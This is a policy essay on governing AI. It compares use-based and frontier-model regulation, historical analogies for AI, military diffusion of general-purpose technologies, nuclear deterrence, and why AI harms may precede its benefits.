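The European Union mostly regulates AI by use, much as governments regulated early computing. Under its AI Act, a person who asks a model for help with a poem has no duties, but an employer who uses the same model to rank job applicants is operating a high-risk system, which requires human oversight. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, however the models are used, with stricter duties for models that took more than 10^25 operations to train.

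*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that focus on the most capable models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three had become law by early December 2026.

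Each approach can prevent harms that the other misses. A rule about hiring can stop a crude program that rejects applicants unfairly, which no test of frontier capabilities would detect. Such rules don't work against an extortionist, who has no regulator. A check before release could keep a dangerous tool from the extortionist, and for a model with public weights it is the last chance to do so. But that check comes too late for models a company already uses internally, such as the unreleased models that found the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would partly address this problem by placing government evaluators inside AI companies.

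Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues for treating AI as three kinds of technology at once. Its worst risks resemble those of nuclear technology and call for independent audits, incident reports and export controls. Its effect on work resembles that of the Industrial Revolution and calls for retraining, wage insurance and competition policy. It also continues the history of computing, in which access spread widely while production stayed with a few large companies. Makrehchi would apply ordinary standards and liability to everyday uses of AI and reserve stronger measures, such as staged deployment, for extreme uses.

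Makrehchi recommends both openness and containment, which fits a technology with a mixed profile better than a policy based on any one analogy. But the analogies can lead to opposite policies. Publishing model weights is a good remedy if the main danger is that a few companies will control AI, but it may be the worst thing a developer could do if the main danger is that anyone could use AI to attack a power grid. The three analogies are not enough to determine how much openness to give up for containment, or the reverse.

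Makrehchi also finds reassurance in history, since earlier upheavals eventually became governable through new institutions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can only look back on upheavals that civilisation survived.

### Who gains military power

A technology's profile also affects rivalry between states. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, argue that general-purpose technologies, unlike weapons such as the submarine, change military power over decades, by slightly improving many parts of an army and raising the output of the factories that supply it.

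Their main case is electricity. It gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones, radio and electric controls for guns, not the army-destroying rays that popular writers expected in the 1890s. Even these came slowly. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Skilled people were also hard to keep. Before the First World War, a US Army electrician-sergeant earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

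Ding and Dafoe therefore expect the gains to go to countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology. Russia, unlike Britain, lacked a strong electrical industry. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could listen to Russian marching orders. The Germans took about 100,000 prisoners. To check whether Russia was bad at all new technology, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, where it did much better. British submarines in the Baltic sank 15 merchant vessels, and Russia's Bars class sank eight.

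These are small numbers, and they depend on where the submarines patrolled as well as how good they were. But the contrast makes sense, because a poor country can gather enough specialists to build a few dozen submarines, while equipping a whole army with radios takes thousands of technicians and a supply of parts.

Applied to AI, the theory predicts that countries with many ordinary AI engineers will gain more than countries with a few brilliant researchers, and that the strongest militaries may increase their lead. Drezner expects general-purpose technologies to reduce differences between countries more than expensive state projects do. Horowitz thinks in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI could also reduce these differences if military uses stay close to commercial ones, but could widen them if computing is very expensive or the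 best applications are purely military.

The disagreement is partly about what it means for a technology to spread. Access to AI has spread quickly, since the best public models are only some months behind the frontier. Use has spread much less evenly, even among rich countries, which supports Ding and Dafoe's view. They suggest, by analogy with electricity, that AI's largest military effects could take until about the 2050s to appear. That may be right for logistics and maintenance, but it looks too slow for cyber operations, where an attacker can use a new model the day it comes out.

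### AI and mutual nuclear vulnerability

The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues' volume, doubts that the first country to build much more advanced AI could dominate all the others, as some strategists fear, if the others have well-protected nuclear weapons. The United States cannot safely invade North Korea even though it is vastly richer and has thousands more warheads, and AI that made it richer still would not change that.

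To escape this mutual vulnerability, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed practically every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon doubts that AI could provide either. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at the same moment, without ever having rehearsed the strike under real conditions. If the strike depended on 1,000 separate steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working, it would have only about a 37% chance of success. The defender could respond to any backups in the plan by adding decoys. A missile shield would face similar problems, and a country that could no longer rely on missiles might smuggle bombs across the border as traffickers smuggle drugs.

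Fearon argues persuasively against the idea of a sudden, safe victory, but the argument is weaker for the period before countermeasures are in place, because many of them take time. If AI made submarines easier to find within a year, their owner might need much longer to replace them. Brundage warns that a government that believed it was about to lose its deterrent might feel it had to strike first, even if it was wrong. Fearon accepts that AI could set off dangerous new arms races. The argument also offers little reassurance to the great majority of countries, which have no nuclear weapons.

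Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can be sure of striking back, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful. Fearon's account answers part of this worry about the nuclear analogy, since it implies that AI does have such a point for one purpose, conquering a nuclear-armed state.

Fearon worries more about AI helping individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. Jones makes the related point that the world has been able to manage nuclear weapons because so few people have them.

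### When one broken link is enough

Jones uses weak links to explain why AI's harms could arrive sooner than its benefits. The standard illustration, which Conversable Economist quotes from Jones, is the space shuttle Challenger. It was lost in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber O-ring seals brittle. Engineers could have doubled the quality of every other part and still lost the shuttle.

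A large economic gain from AI requires improvements to most of the weak links in an economy, so it can come only after hospitals, builders and schools change how they work. An attacker may need to break only one link. Jones gives the financial system and a virology laboratory as examples. AI can therefore do deep harm in one domain before it brings broad benefits.

The same lopsidedness affects defence. Suppose a country has 100 vital systems, each with a 0.1% chance a year of a disastrous breach. The chance of at least one disaster is about 10%. If AI makes attackers ten times as likely to succeed, that chance rises to 63%. Suppose AI also offers a defence that restores the old level of safety, and 90 of the 100 operators install it. The chance falls to 17%, still well above the original 10%. The ten operators without the defence account for more than half of the remaining risk, and real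 attackers would look for them. But with a productivity tool, 90% adoption would bring a large share of the possible gain.

Jones concludes that governments should spend far more on safety. American officials commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. Spread over two decades, that is about 5% of national income a year. Jones concedes that this ignores how well the spending would work. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the justified spending would fall to about 0.5% of national income a year. That is still more than the $100 billion a year, or a third of 1%, that Jones considers easy to justify in the United States. The 1% risk is the weak point in the argument, since nobody has a reliable estimate of it.

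Jones also suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety, because AI companies do not bear the full cost of the risks they create. The tax would be easy to collect from a small number of manufacturers and buyers. It would also apply equally to chips used by a hospital and chips used by a reckless laboratory.

The case for expecting harm first would be much weaker if defences improved as fast as attacks. Fearon notes that AI good enough to find new ways into computer systems should also be good at finding and closing them, so the net effect is unclear if both sides have it. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the attacker still has the advantage, because a defender has to cover everything. But software defenders can test a program before anyone else sees it, and one correction can protect millions of copies. Whether this offsets the attacker's advantage depends on how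 quickly people install the correction.

Society can also withstand the failure of one part better than a space shuttle can. If one bank fails, customers can use another, and a hospital with its own generator can keep running through a power cut. This spare capacity reduces the harm from an attack even if it doesn't stop the attack. Some benefits of AI could also come early, since a single new medicine could save many lives long before AI had changed most of the economy.

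An attack can also fail at any of its steps. Fearon points out that somebody who learns how to make a biological or chemical agent still has to manufacture and deliver it, which is difficult and easier to detect. If an attack takes ten steps, each with an even chance of success, it will work about once in a thousand attempts. If AI makes five of those steps certain, the attack will work about once in 32 attempts. That is a frightening increase, but the other five steps still stop most attempts. An agent that spreads by itself would remove some of those steps, which is why Fearon particularly worries about highly infectious ones. The remaining steps are mostly physical, so companies that sell synthetic DNA can still check who is buying it and what it is for, even if the buyer has learned from a model how to use it.
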